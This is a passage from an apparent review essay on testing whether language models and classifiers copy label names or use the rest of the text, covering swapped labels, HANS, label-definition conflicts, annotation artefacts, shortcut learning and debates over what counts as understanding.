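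Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot learn swapped labels, partly because a measure called the semantic override rate was zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which no answer can do, so it is always zero. The accuracy of 47.4 per cent is better evidence, although it could mean that the model was guessing, repeating labels or following the swap about half the time.

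A November 2026 experiment shows how an even split can arise in a model that does use the examples. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) compares prompts that use natural labels, such as "animal" and "food", with prompts that exchange them. For each prompt, let m be the logarithm of the probability of the label that the examples call for, divided by the probability of the other label. Then

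R = (m_natural + m_exchanged) / 2

is the part that follows the examples, and

P = (m_natural − m_exchanged) / 2

is the part that follows the meaning of the words. In three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, R was 2.7 to 2.9 and P was 2.2 to 2.7. Taking R = 2.8 and P = 2.4, m is 5.2 with natural labels, which means a probability of 99.5 per cent for the label the examples call for. With exchanged labels m is only 0.4, or 60 per cent, because the two influences nearly cancel out.

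Made-up labels have no meaning that could help or hinder a model. Consistent with this, *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models learn arbitrary labels more slowly than natural ones but faster than exchanged ones. In Rostami's test of image models with four made-up labels, Qwen2-VL-7B's score rose from 32 to 80 per cent as the number of examples grew to 16, while the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B's rose only from 28 to 35 per cent. All four commercial models learned made-up labels, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its poor result with natural labels does not mean that it cannot learn from examples.

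### Copying the nearest example or applying a rule

Even when labels are made up, a model can copy the label of the most similar example. If a review resembles an example labelled "foo", copying "foo" will often be correct. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) therefore compares a language model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the labels of the same retrieved examples. Like the string search, this classifier shows the score that copying alone can reach.

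Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which copying and learning lead to different answers. Each prompt defines word endings, for example "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three of the four combinations on made-up words, including "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and asks for many big wugs. Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um". The measure is

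P(copy) = p_copied / (p_copied + p_correct),

where the two terms are the probabilities of these two answers.

Of 17 open models, six had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight had at most 0.30, and three fell between. Size did not determine which models copied, since Pythia-12B did, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions. The task is about word endings, so the results may not apply directly to sorting texts by topic.

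### Training models to rely less on copying

Further training can change how a model uses examples. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes training on prompts whose labels are arbitrary symbols. Models that had lost the ability to follow swapped labels when they were trained to follow instructions regained it after this training. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that models copied blindly more often after training on prompts with only similar examples than after training on prompts with contrasting ones.

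Yang and colleagues tried two kinds of training on SmolLM2-1.7B. In the first, 3 per cent of the training text was artificial documents containing definitions of word endings, followed by prompts to supply them. P(copy) fell from 0.82 to nearly zero. In the second, the model trained on short exercises, each with a definition of a label, term or rule followed by a question that could be answered only from the definition. Accuracy with made-up labels was higher than after training on the documents used to create the exercises, by 17.6 points on a set of questions sorted by type, 17.2 points on encyclopedia topics and only 3.7 points on questions from Yahoo. The exercises did not change P(copy) on the word-ending task, so a model that has learned to follow new label meanings may still copy the nearest example on another task.

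## Adding a label word where the label is wrong

An article about football usually contains the word "football". Counting and deletion mostly deal with such texts, where the label word names the correct label. The reverse test adds a label word to a text about something else and checks whether the prediction follows that word or the rest of the text.

### Five ways to create a conflict

Suppose a classifier sorts news items into classes that include football and cricket. Each of these sentences contains the name of a wrong class:

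| Design | Example | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "This is not about football: the council is closing two libraries." | Local politics |
| Passing mention | "The orchestra gave its last concert in the old football stadium." | Music |
| Quotation | "'Banking is like football,' the chairman told shareholders, and announced a loss." | Business |
| Another class's name inserted | "Football: the central bank raised interest rates on Thursday." | Economy |
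| A word with a second meaning | "A male cricket chirps by rubbing its wings together." | Nature |

A string search would get all five wrong. People would find most of them easy, but the inserted heading is doubtful because a reader could think it gives the label.

Some collections already contain such conflicts, such as Shahid and Iqbal's X-ray reports that name a finding but don't have its label. These texts are more natural than edited ones, but they have no matching version without the word.

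### Measuring how often the prediction follows the word

Each test text needs a second version with a neutral word in the same place, such as "city stadium" for "football stadium". The measure is the difference between two shares:

effect = (share labelled "football" with the label word) − (share labelled "football" with the neutral word)

Suppose none of 200 articles is about football. The classifier labels 58 of them (29%) "football" when they contain the added word "football", and 6 (3%) when they contain a neutral word instead. The effect is 29 − 3 = 26 percentage points. Without the neutral version, the six articles that the classifier gets wrong anyway would count as evidence of copying.

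The loss of accuracy is less precise, because the added word can also push a text into a third class. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) uses the flip rate, which is the share of items whose prediction changes between two versions. In the example, 54 articles might move to "football", 2 away from it and 8 between other classes. The flip rate is then 64/200 = 32 per cent, but only the first two groups are evidence about copying. McNemar's test can compare the 54 moves to "football" with the 2 moves away from it.

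### HANS

Many later conflict tests follow a design from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Some text classifiers use such a model by turning each label name into a hypothesis, such as "This text is about football." If the model relies on shared words, the classifier may accept that hypothesis for a text about a concert in a football stadium.

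McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models learn to answer "follows" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. In MNLI, a training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, 2,158 pairs support this rule and only 261 contradict it. McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS, a test set in which every pair shares its words. It targets the general rule and two narrower versions of it:

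| Rule that a model might use | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any sentence made of the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Accept any unbroken run of words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Accept any complete clause or phrase | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

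For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. The hypothesis therefore follows from the premise in half of the 30,000 pairs, and a model that rejects every hypothesis gets that half wrong. They chose nouns and verbs that still make sense when the subject and object are swapped, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just for being absurd, like "The book read the student".

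On HANS, four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were nearly always right when the second sentence of a pair followed from the first. On the other pairs they mostly scored below 10 per cent. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so scores this low are strong evidence of a systematic error. BERT had scored 84 per cent on MNLI's own test. On HANS it got 39 per cent right on one type of pair (such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor") and none right on pairs that only swap subject and object.

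McCoy and colleagues also tested people on a sample of the pairs. Three linguists scored 97 per cent, while 95 online workers averaged 76 per cent. The workers did about equally well when the second sentence followed from the first (75 per cent) and when it didn't (77 per cent), so the shared words did not mislead them as they misled the models.

Adding 30,000 pairs built from the same templates to the training data largely fixed the problem, except for a model that ignores word order. When the researchers left some templates out of training, the results were mixed. BERT scored zero on passive examples where the hypothesis does follow from the premise, perhaps because it had learned from the remaining templates to reject every passive example. A model can thus pass a conflict test by learning a new cue from the test's templates.

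### Language models on HANS

*UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT still fails HANS after ordinary training on MNLI. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran several language models on samples of HANS in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* The table combines the two sets of results, in per cent correct. The last three columns cover pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first, with one column for each rule.

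| Model | Pairs that follow | Any shared words | Unbroken run | Complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on MNLI | over 97 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 59 to 70 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 96 to 97 | 100 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 62 to 78 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, three examples | about 100 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

The last row resembles BERT's result, but this pattern could come from either reliance on shared words or always answering "follows", because all pairs in HANS share their words. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs helps to separate these explanations. ChatGLM3-6B, another model in the study, scored 100 and 0 per cent on the two halves of HANS when its prompt contained three examples. On an MNLI sample with three equally common labels, it scored 35.6 per cent, close to the 33 per cent that a constant answer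 would get. Llama 2 scored 57.8 per cent on that sample, so it was not giving a constant answer, and reliance on shared words is the more likely explanation.

Later models do better on HANS. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, put eight solved examples in each prompt. GPT-4o scored 88 per cent, Gemini 1.5 Pro 87 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 73. When the models first had to write a reason for every possible label, Gemini 2.0 Flash rose to 85 per cent and GPT-4o to 89. These scores are averages over pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and pairs where it doesn't. If half of the pairs are of each kind, a model could score 73 per cent by getting all of the first kind right and only 46 per cent of the second.

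Memorised test items probably don't explain the improvement. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) searched the pretraining text of two models they had trained and found little or nothing from HANS. They also found that Llama 3.1 and Mistral models did poorly without examples and much better with just one.

Newer models can still come to depend on the cue when trained on a dataset where the cue predicts the label. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on a small part of MNLI. The model then scored 92 per cent on MNLI. On HANS, it scored 99.9 per cent on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, but 39.2 per cent on pairs where it does not. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the two HANS scores were 99.2 and 45.1 per cent.

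All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### A wrong diagnosis in a patient's history

Gao and colleagues also inserted the name of a wrong class directly. Their classifier, again Llama 3.1 8B, read an invented patient history and chose among five diagnoses. Some histories suggested a diagnosis early on, without adding medical evidence. In these cases, the suggestion was right 70 per cent of the time in training but always wrong in the test.

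Accuracy was 65.8 per cent on histories without a suggestion and 37.0 per cent on the same histories with a misleading one. Training had rewarded the model for using the suggestions, because repeating them would have been right 70 per cent of the time, more often than the model was right from the evidence alone. The low score therefore reflects the effect of making a cue that was useful in training unreliable in the test.

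Gao and colleagues then changed the training. For each example they added one version with good advice (to treat suggestions as hypotheses) and one with bad advice. The training rewarded the right answer after the good advice and penalised it after the bad. Accuracy with misleading suggestions rose to 45.2 per cent, 23 points below accuracy without them after the same training. Putting both pieces of advice into an ordinary instruction lowered accuracy to 20.7 per cent.

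The study reports accuracy but not how many of the wrong answers were the suggested diagnosis. The histories without a suggestion have no neutral sentence in its place, so some of the loss in accuracy could come from the extra text.

### Alarming words in harmless questions

Some systems try to detect harmful requests with a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, usually those at the last token of the request. The model has processed the whole request by then, so these activations could in principle reflect what a word like "kill" means in context.

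In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested such detectors on the XSTest questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The detectors wrongly flagged 40 to 80 per cent of these questions as harmful.

This is the second-meaning design, except that "kill" is a word associated with the class rather than its name. Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to such trigger words. The false-alarm rate alone doesn't show whether the word is responsible, since a detector might also react to the rest of the question, such as "how to". Asking how to *stop* a Python process would be the neutral version. If the detector flagged 60 per cent of questions with the alarming words and 10 per cent without them, the words would account for 50 percentage points.

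### Option names against their definitions

A conflict can also occur in the list of options. Many decision models accept a short name and a written definition for each option, such as "billing" with the definition "invoices, payments and refunds". Azizi and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the name or the definition. They ran four open models, three from the LAYA family and one called VON, on 833 items that asked either for the sentiment of a film review or whether one sentence follows from another.

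In the conflicting version, each definition was correct but appeared next to the name of a different class. An answer counted as right if it matched the definition. The table gives the accuracy of one LAYA model and of VON.

| What the request contained | LAYA | VON |
|---|---|---|
| Usual names and definitions | 0.849 | 0.851 |
| Usual names, no definitions | 0.856 | 0.510 |
| Names A and B, with definitions | 0.797 | 0.851 |
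| Names A and B, no definitions | 0.569 | 0.510 |
| Names that contradict the definitions | 0.136 | 0.851 |

The LAYA model could use the definitions, since they raised its accuracy from 0.569 to 0.797 when the names were only letters, but it hardly used them when a meaningful name was present. On a task with two classes, a model that relied only on the names would drop from its usual 0.849 to 1 − 0.849 = 0.151. LAYA scored about that low, at 0.136.

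The cause was one line of code. LAYA's program writes each option into the model's input as the name followed by the definition, while VON's writes only the definition. When Azizi and colleagues removed the names from LAYA's input without retraining the model, LAYA's accuracy on the conflicting requests rose from 0.136 to 0.807. When they added the names to VON's input, VON's accuracy on those requests fell from 0.851 to 0.228.

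One objection is that a contradictory request has no right answer. Someone who sees the name "positive" next to a definition of negative reviews may reasonably suspect that the definition is wrong. Azizi and colleagues accept this and rely more on a comparison without contradictions. They generated support tickets with a rule for each, such as escalating a ticket if a customer on the Enterprise plan asks for a refund. The rule appeared only in the definitions. The LAYA model scored 0.742 when the options were named "escalate" and "hold", and 0.893 when they were named A and B. With "escalate" and "hold" swapped, it scored 0.836, which is also higher than with the correct names. Names can therefore make a model use a definition less well, and not only by pulling its answer towards the class they name.

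Language models that score the option names show a similar weakness. On the conflicting film-review and inference items, Mistral-7B fell from 0.833 to 0.529 and Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.755 to 0.207.

Checking only the low-confidence answers would be a poor way to catch such errors by the LAYA model. With the usual names, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in 81 per cent of comparisons. With contradictory names, this fell to 24 per cent, so the most confident answers were the most likely to be wrong.

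Replacing label names with letters or codes helps only if the definitions explain what each label means. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested a Russian model that receives option names without definitions. On the same 1,000 questions with five options each, the model scored 0.96 with ordinary Russian words, 0.78 with office slang and 0.27 with unexplained letter codes, where guessing gives 0.20.

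Azizi and colleagues also tested negation by putting "Is it false that" in front of yes/no questions. A model that takes the negation into account should reverse its answer. The LAYA model's probabilities hardly changed, and its accuracy fell from 64 to 36 per cent. VON's accuracy fell from 74 to 26 per cent, although misleading names had not affected it, so passing one kind of conflict test is poor evidence that a model will pass another.

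### Measuring which of two cues is stronger

The tests so far give an already trained classifier texts with conflicting cues. The feature-strength method also controls the training data. It trains a classifier on texts where two cues always occur together, then tests it on texts where they conflict.

For example, the training set may contain only Spanish texts with computer code, labelled X, and English prose, labelled Y. Language and code predict the label equally well. The test set contains Spanish prose and English texts with code. A classifier that has learned to recognise the language labels the Spanish prose X and the English texts Y, and one that has learned to recognise code does the opposite.

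The result for a pair of cues is the average of two log-odds, one from each kind of test text:

d = ½ × (log-odds for the language answer on Spanish prose + log-odds for the language answer on English code)

If the classifier gives the language answer a probability of 0.95 on Spanish prose and 0.90 on English code, the log-odds are log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, so d = 2.57. A negative d would mean that the classifier mostly follows the presence of code.

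Each cue then gets one strength s, chosen so that s_1 − s_2 is as close as possible to d for any two cues. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. An experiment with the language model Qwen3-1.7B covered 37 cues in 663 pairs. Strengths calculated without a given pair predicted which of its two cues would win in 92 per cent of cases when the whole model was trained, and in 97 per cent for a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations.

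The strongest cues included language and spelling with digits in place of letters, while the weakest included lying and harmful advice. This may help explain the false alarms on XSTest. If the harmful requests in a training set share a vocabulary, a detector may learn the vocabulary because it is the stronger cue.

Some cues were a single planted word, such as "walnut", which is similar to inserting a label name. Training the whole model made it rely on many of these planted strings more than one would expect from their small effect on the activations.

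To apply the method to label names, one would train a classifier on football articles that contain the word "football" and articles on other topics that do not. The test set would have football articles without the word and articles on other topics with it. This test set would combine the deletion test with the reverse test, and d would measure whether the word or the topic has more influence on the classifier's predictions.

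The training data can also include some of the conflicting texts. Adding one kind, labelled according to the weaker cue, made the classifier follow that cue on the other kind in 69 per cent of pairs. Stating the intended cue in the prompt usually helped when the whole model was trained but made little difference to probes.

The strengths come from training sets where the two cues always indicate the same label. Real collections usually contain some football articles without the word, so a classifier trained on them may rely on the word less than its strength suggests. Language models both wrote and checked the passages, and the experimenters consider this the main possible source of error.

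### Checking the gold label again

An inserted word can change what a text is about. A concert review that mentions the football stadium once is still about music, but three paragraphs on the stadium's history may justify a second label. If the gold label stays the same, the test counts a correct prediction of the second label as copying.

Even a logically harmless addition can cause doubt about the correct label. Yuan and colleagues added statements that are always true, such as "and green is not red", to the hypotheses of MNLI pairs. They kept the original labels, because adding a true statement does not change whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6 to 54.3 per cent. But a careful reader might choose "neutral" instead of "follows" because the premise does not mention colours.

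The sentences had also become strange, which may have lowered the score as much as the word "not" did. In another version, Yuan and colleagues inserted phrases such as "red is red" five times, with no negation, and GPT-4 scored 67.4 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two edits differ in length and position, but it suggests that the odd text alone could have caused a good part of the 31-point loss.

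People should therefore label the edited texts afresh, without seeing the original label or knowing which word is new. At least two people should read both versions of each text, one with the label word and one with the neutral word. The safest approach is to keep only the texts whose gold label they confirm in both versions, and to report how many were dropped. The readers can also mark texts that sound unnatural, so that the effect can be calculated without those texts.

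As in deletion tests, an effect on a small share of articles shrinks when averaged over all articles. If 2 per cent of real articles mention football in passing and the effect on them is 26 points, the classifier mislabels about one article in 200 by following the word.

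## What the tests show about understanding

Getting from a test result to "the model copies" or "the model understands" takes several steps, and each needs its own evidence.

### Available, used and needed

A label is *available* if the text reveals it. A model *uses* the label's name if changing the name would change the output on at least some texts, and *needs* the name if it would get the text wrong without it. A model can only need a name it uses, and can only use one that is available, but a name can be available without being used, or used without being needed. In the French decisions, the court's name was usually available, yet masking it lowered the models' scores by a median of about one point.

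| Claim | Tests that bear on it | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The label is available | Gold match rate, string search | The text may give the label away in other words |
| The model uses it | Adding wrong names; also deletion, if accuracy falls | The model may use the name only when other evidence is weak |
| The model needs it | Deletion with a random-deletion control; unedited texts without the name | The model may need the name in shorter or vaguer texts |

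Deletion and insertion tests can give different results for the same classifier. A classifier that recognises match reports without the word "football" may still use the word when it is present, and so label a text about a concert in a football stadium as football.

### Matches without copying, and copying without matches

An article about birds will normally contain the word "birds". An ornithologist sorting articles would also use that word as a label, and avoiding it would make the labels worse. A match between text and label therefore doesn't show that a classifier copied the label, even when nearly all of its correct labels match the text, as with GROOV's new labels.

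A correct label that doesn't appear in the input is equally weak evidence of understanding. A listing for a Dyson may never say "vacuum cleaner", but a classifier can still label it correctly by learning the brand name, and it will then put a Dyson hair dryer in the wrong category. Similarly, if a newspaper's house style puts "who has died aged" in every obituary, a classifier can recognise the obituaries by those four words and miss obituaries elsewhere that don't use them. Both classifiers would have a copy rate of zero, even though each is matching a string.

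### Annotation artefacts

Research on annotation artefacts shows how easily people move from finding that a pattern is available to a classifier to concluding that the classifier uses it. Annotation artefacts are patterns that the writers of a dataset left in it by accident. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. Its makers gave paid workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write three hypotheses: one true, one possibly true and one false.

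Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It chose the right label in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the majority baseline. Many workers had written false hypotheses by adding "nobody" or "no", or by saying that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity.

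Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test pairs into easy ones, which this classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4 per cent on the easy pairs and 72.7 on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The gap fits that conclusion, but the hard pairs may also be hard for other reasons. A model that used only the same cues as the classifier would have scored close to zero on the hard pairs, so the best model must have used something else as well.

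In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested directly whether models use the premise. They took 300 SNLI pairs that a weak model had labelled correctly, in most cases probably from the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that a different label became right. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise had her walking the ox in a green field, and the new one had her riding it through the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would repeat its old answer and be wrong. RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, was right on about 73 per cent of the rewritten pairs, but on only 42 per cent of those whose label changed from "possibly true" to "true".

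The artefacts were available to this model, but its predictions mostly did not depend on them. This result does not hold for every model. The 2023 study *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* repeated the test on more tasks and found that reliance on part of the input depends on the task and the data.

A test that finds no cue can also mislead. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, made three copies of every SNLI pair, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. This dataset would pass the artefact test because a classifier that sees only the hypothesis can do no better than chance, yet a classifier that also sees the premise can copy the label from it.

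Feng and colleagues found that adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised a BERT classifier's accuracy on the real SNLI from 70.1 to 74.6 per cent. Given only "camera" from the premise, for example, the classifier correctly rejected "The young boy is crying", apparently because children in the training captions tend to smile at cameras. Someone listing suspicious words to check for would not have thought to include "camera".

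### An audit in which deleting the phrases changed little

Failure attribution is the task of finding where an AI agent's run went wrong. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined several datasets for this task. One contains 311 runs, each 30 steps long, of an agent doing household tasks in a text game. The dataset's makers caused an error at one step in each run. Finding the error should require comparing steps, for instance to notice that the agent plans to put down a book it never found.

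Xu and Gao trained a classifier that scores each step by its words, without seeing any other step, and picks the step with the highest score. It found the error in all 311 runs, and its most heavily weighted words included "already", "so" and "now". Some faulty steps contained recurring phrases such as "Repetitive loop", so Xu and Gao deleted every passage that began with one of four such phrases and trained the classifier again. It still found 306 of the 311 errors, or 98.4 per cent.

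The mistake may be obvious enough in the faulty steps that a careful reader could spot it from a single step, or the steps may contain traces of how the error arose. Xu and Gao could not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the small loss after deletion is evidence only about the deleted phrases.

Three general language models that had not been trained on this dataset did much worse than the classifier. GPT-4.1 found 58.8 per cent of the errors, so it clearly did not use all the information available. In 53 runs, the faulty step used a stock phrase about repetition that came close to identifying it as the error, but GPT-4.1 found the error in only 8 of them. It found the error in 175 of the 257 other runs where that step contained reasoning.

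In 310 of the runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the error, a side effect of how the dataset was made. Four models trained on the dataset's labels scored 99.7 to 100 per cent. When Xu and Gao filled the later steps with plausible reasoning, these models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while those of the word-based classifier and the untrained models fell by at most 9.

The trained models' answers evidently depended on the reasoning stopping at the error. But when the stopping point was moved to the last step, at most 8.4 per cent of the answers changed to follow it. A test that only checked whether the answers follow the cue would have missed this dependence. A text classifier could pass the reverse test in the same way if it ignored "football" in a concert review but still relied on the word to label a match report.

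*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows that the gold labels themselves can also be a problem. In τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, replaying the run can confirm a decisive step in only 11.1 per cent of failures. For the others, the label is a convention that rules based on position alone can exploit. Such rules fall to near chance when scored only on the confirmed failures. Catalogue labels are often conventions too. A classifier could not work out from a better understanding of the product whether a shop files it under "eyebrow pencils" or "eye make-up".

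### Shortcuts as failure under changed conditions

Geirhos and colleagues call a cue a shortcut if it fails when the data change. Their toy example is a network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all predict the label equally well, the last because the moons are smaller. The network had learned location, but this shows only when it is tested on pictures with the objects in new places.

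This definition is especially useful because it needs no list of suspicious words and no theory of what goes on inside the model. It addresses whether the classifier will keep working, which is what a user most needs to know. It also comes with a rule about the burden of proof, which Geirhos and colleagues adapt from Morgan's Canon, a principle in animal psychology. They advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut adequately explains the result. They give the example of rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint.

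An adequate explanation has to cover all the results, though. A string search could explain the models' scores on the Polish court decisions before Ovcharov masked the names, but not after. Anyone who still suspects a shortcut there has to identify another cue.

The weakness is that the result depends on which changes someone tries. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of test. An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as the name of the stadium in a concert review, and the prediction should stay the same. A sensitivity test makes a small change that alters the right label, as Srikanth and Rudinger did, and the prediction should change too. A classifier needs to pass both, since one that outputs "music" for every text passes any invariance test.

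The changed texts may also be hard for reasons unrelated to the cue. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) tested a large RoBERTa model on pairs of sentences that share most of their words, but in which the second does not follow from the first. The model was right on 56.2 per cent of such pairs in HANS and 93.6 per cent in MNLI. HANS requires grammar that is rare in MNLI, so part of the model's low score on HANS may reflect unfamiliar sentences.

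### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a stricter view. For complex language tasks, they treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. A competency problem is a task in which no word on its own says anything about the label:

p(label | word) = 1 / C for every word and every label,

where C is the number of labels. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually signals praise, but a competent speaker also understands "amazing that anyone paid for this". If a model can score well from such words one at a time, its score reflects how often reviewers use them, and says little about whether the model can combine words into a meaning.

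They also explain why ordinary datasets fall short of this standard. Suppose "amazing" would appear equally often in positive and negative texts, but whoever collects the texts rejects a share r of the negative ones that contain it and draws again. The share of positive texts among those with the word becomes

1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0.2 this is 55.6 per cent. To test whether an observed share p differs from 1/2 in n texts, they compute

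z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n).

For a share of 55.6 per cent, z is about 1.1 with 100 texts, which is well within the range expected by chance, and about 11 with 10,000. Collecting more data in the same way therefore makes the bias easier for a statistician to detect and for a model to learn.

Gardner and colleagues accept that someone who wants a working sentiment classifier should let it use the word "amazing", but they object to treating its score as a measure of language understanding. For label names, their condition would require a test set in which "football" is equally common in articles of every class. Searching for that word would then be useless, and a classifier could succeed only by using the rest of the text.

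Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words is both too little and too much. For example, a training set might contain four texts, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so the words are balanced, but a model can still memorise the four pairs and then fail on "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would leave the model nothing to learn from.

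They also defend the correlations. Texts leave most things unsaid, so a reader needs default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. A listing with only the words "table tennis set" belongs under table tennis, and a classifier that did not make this assumption would be useless.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows that word counts alone are not enough to distinguish good cues from bad ones. In a set of reviews where people like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" preserves the sentiment, while changing it to "the pizza was greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" is the one likely to fail in other data, but recognizing this requires knowledge of the subject. A word can also matter without being correlated with the label. If a dataset contains "delicious" and "not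 delicious" in the right proportions, "delicious" alone predicts nothing, but it still helps determine the meaning of each sentence.

Joshi and colleagues turn this into two probabilities, both about the right label rather than the model's prediction:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the right label would change if another word replaced this one, in texts that have both the word and the label.
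- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into a text with neither would make the label right.

A director's name in a film review has low probabilities of both necessity and sufficiency. In language inference, the word "not" has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency, so even an ideal reader has to use it together with other words.

Whether a label name is necessary or sufficient for a classification depends on the text. "Football" is neither in a long match report, so a good classifier should give the same label after the word is deleted. In a three-word headline the word may be necessary, in which case the classifier should no longer assign the label once the word is gone. Human labels for the edited texts help distinguish these cases.

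The two camps disagree less than their language suggests, because testing a classifier and using one have different requirements. A balanced test set is a good way to find out whether a classifier can label text without relying on the label's name. That doesn't mean the training data should be balanced, or that a classifier is defective because it uses "football" where the word is good evidence.

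### What "understanding" adds

Some researchers would conclude that a classifier understands its input if it kept its accuracy through every change anyone has tried. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes this behavioural approach as the usual one in language research, which has mostly studied understanding as the ability to perform tasks that seem to require it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses the term "functional understanding" for the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and distinguishes it from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have.

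The best argument for judging a classifier's understanding by its behaviour is that people judge one another's understanding the same way. Behaviour also rules out some explanations of how a classifier works. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that imitates intelligence by looking up every reply in an enormous table. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^60 possible texts of 20 words, far too many to store, so a model that handles new and varied texts cannot be looking up whole texts in a table. It could still be relying on a few thousand cue words, which is the more realistic worry about a text classifier.

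Others want evidence about how a model reaches its answers. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, treats whether a model looks answers up in a table or processes internal representations as a question about its algorithm, one that bears on whether it has concepts or understanding. A model can reach the same correct answer in different ways. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined 1,209 facts that a language model had completed correctly and that earlier researchers had taken as examples of recall. In 510 cases the model had probably used a heuristic, such as guessing a country from a person's name, and 365 facts were so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised them. When they sorted such completions into recall, heuristics and guesses, two methods for inspecting the model gave different results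 for each group.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make the fullest case for looking inside the model. They take understanding to mean grasping how things are connected, and look for internal structures that make those connections. One example is a pattern of activity in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It appears in response to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions in several languages, even when they never name it. It reaches full strength only for that bridge. When researchers raised the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model produced text identifying itself as the bridge.

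The same checks would also work for a suspected football classifier. Researchers would look for a pattern that is strong in match reports without the word "football" and weak in a review of a concert in a football stadium. They would then strengthen or suppress that pattern and see whether the predicted label changes. Passing both checks would be better evidence than another good test score, because it would give a reason to expect correct labels on texts unlike any in the test.

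Finding a pattern inside the model that produces football labels would still not show that every football label comes from it. Beckmann and Queloz stress that sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside crude heuristics in the same model, so the useful question is which one handles a given task. Researchers also identify such a pattern by observing which texts activate it and what changes when they alter it, so internal evidence adds to the behavioural tests but also depends on them.

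Neither kind of evidence can answer one objection. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing any Chinese, and concluded that handling symbols is not enough for meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided over this. If Searle is right, a classifier that works only on text does not understand it, whether or not it copies its labels, so no copying test can help decide the issue.

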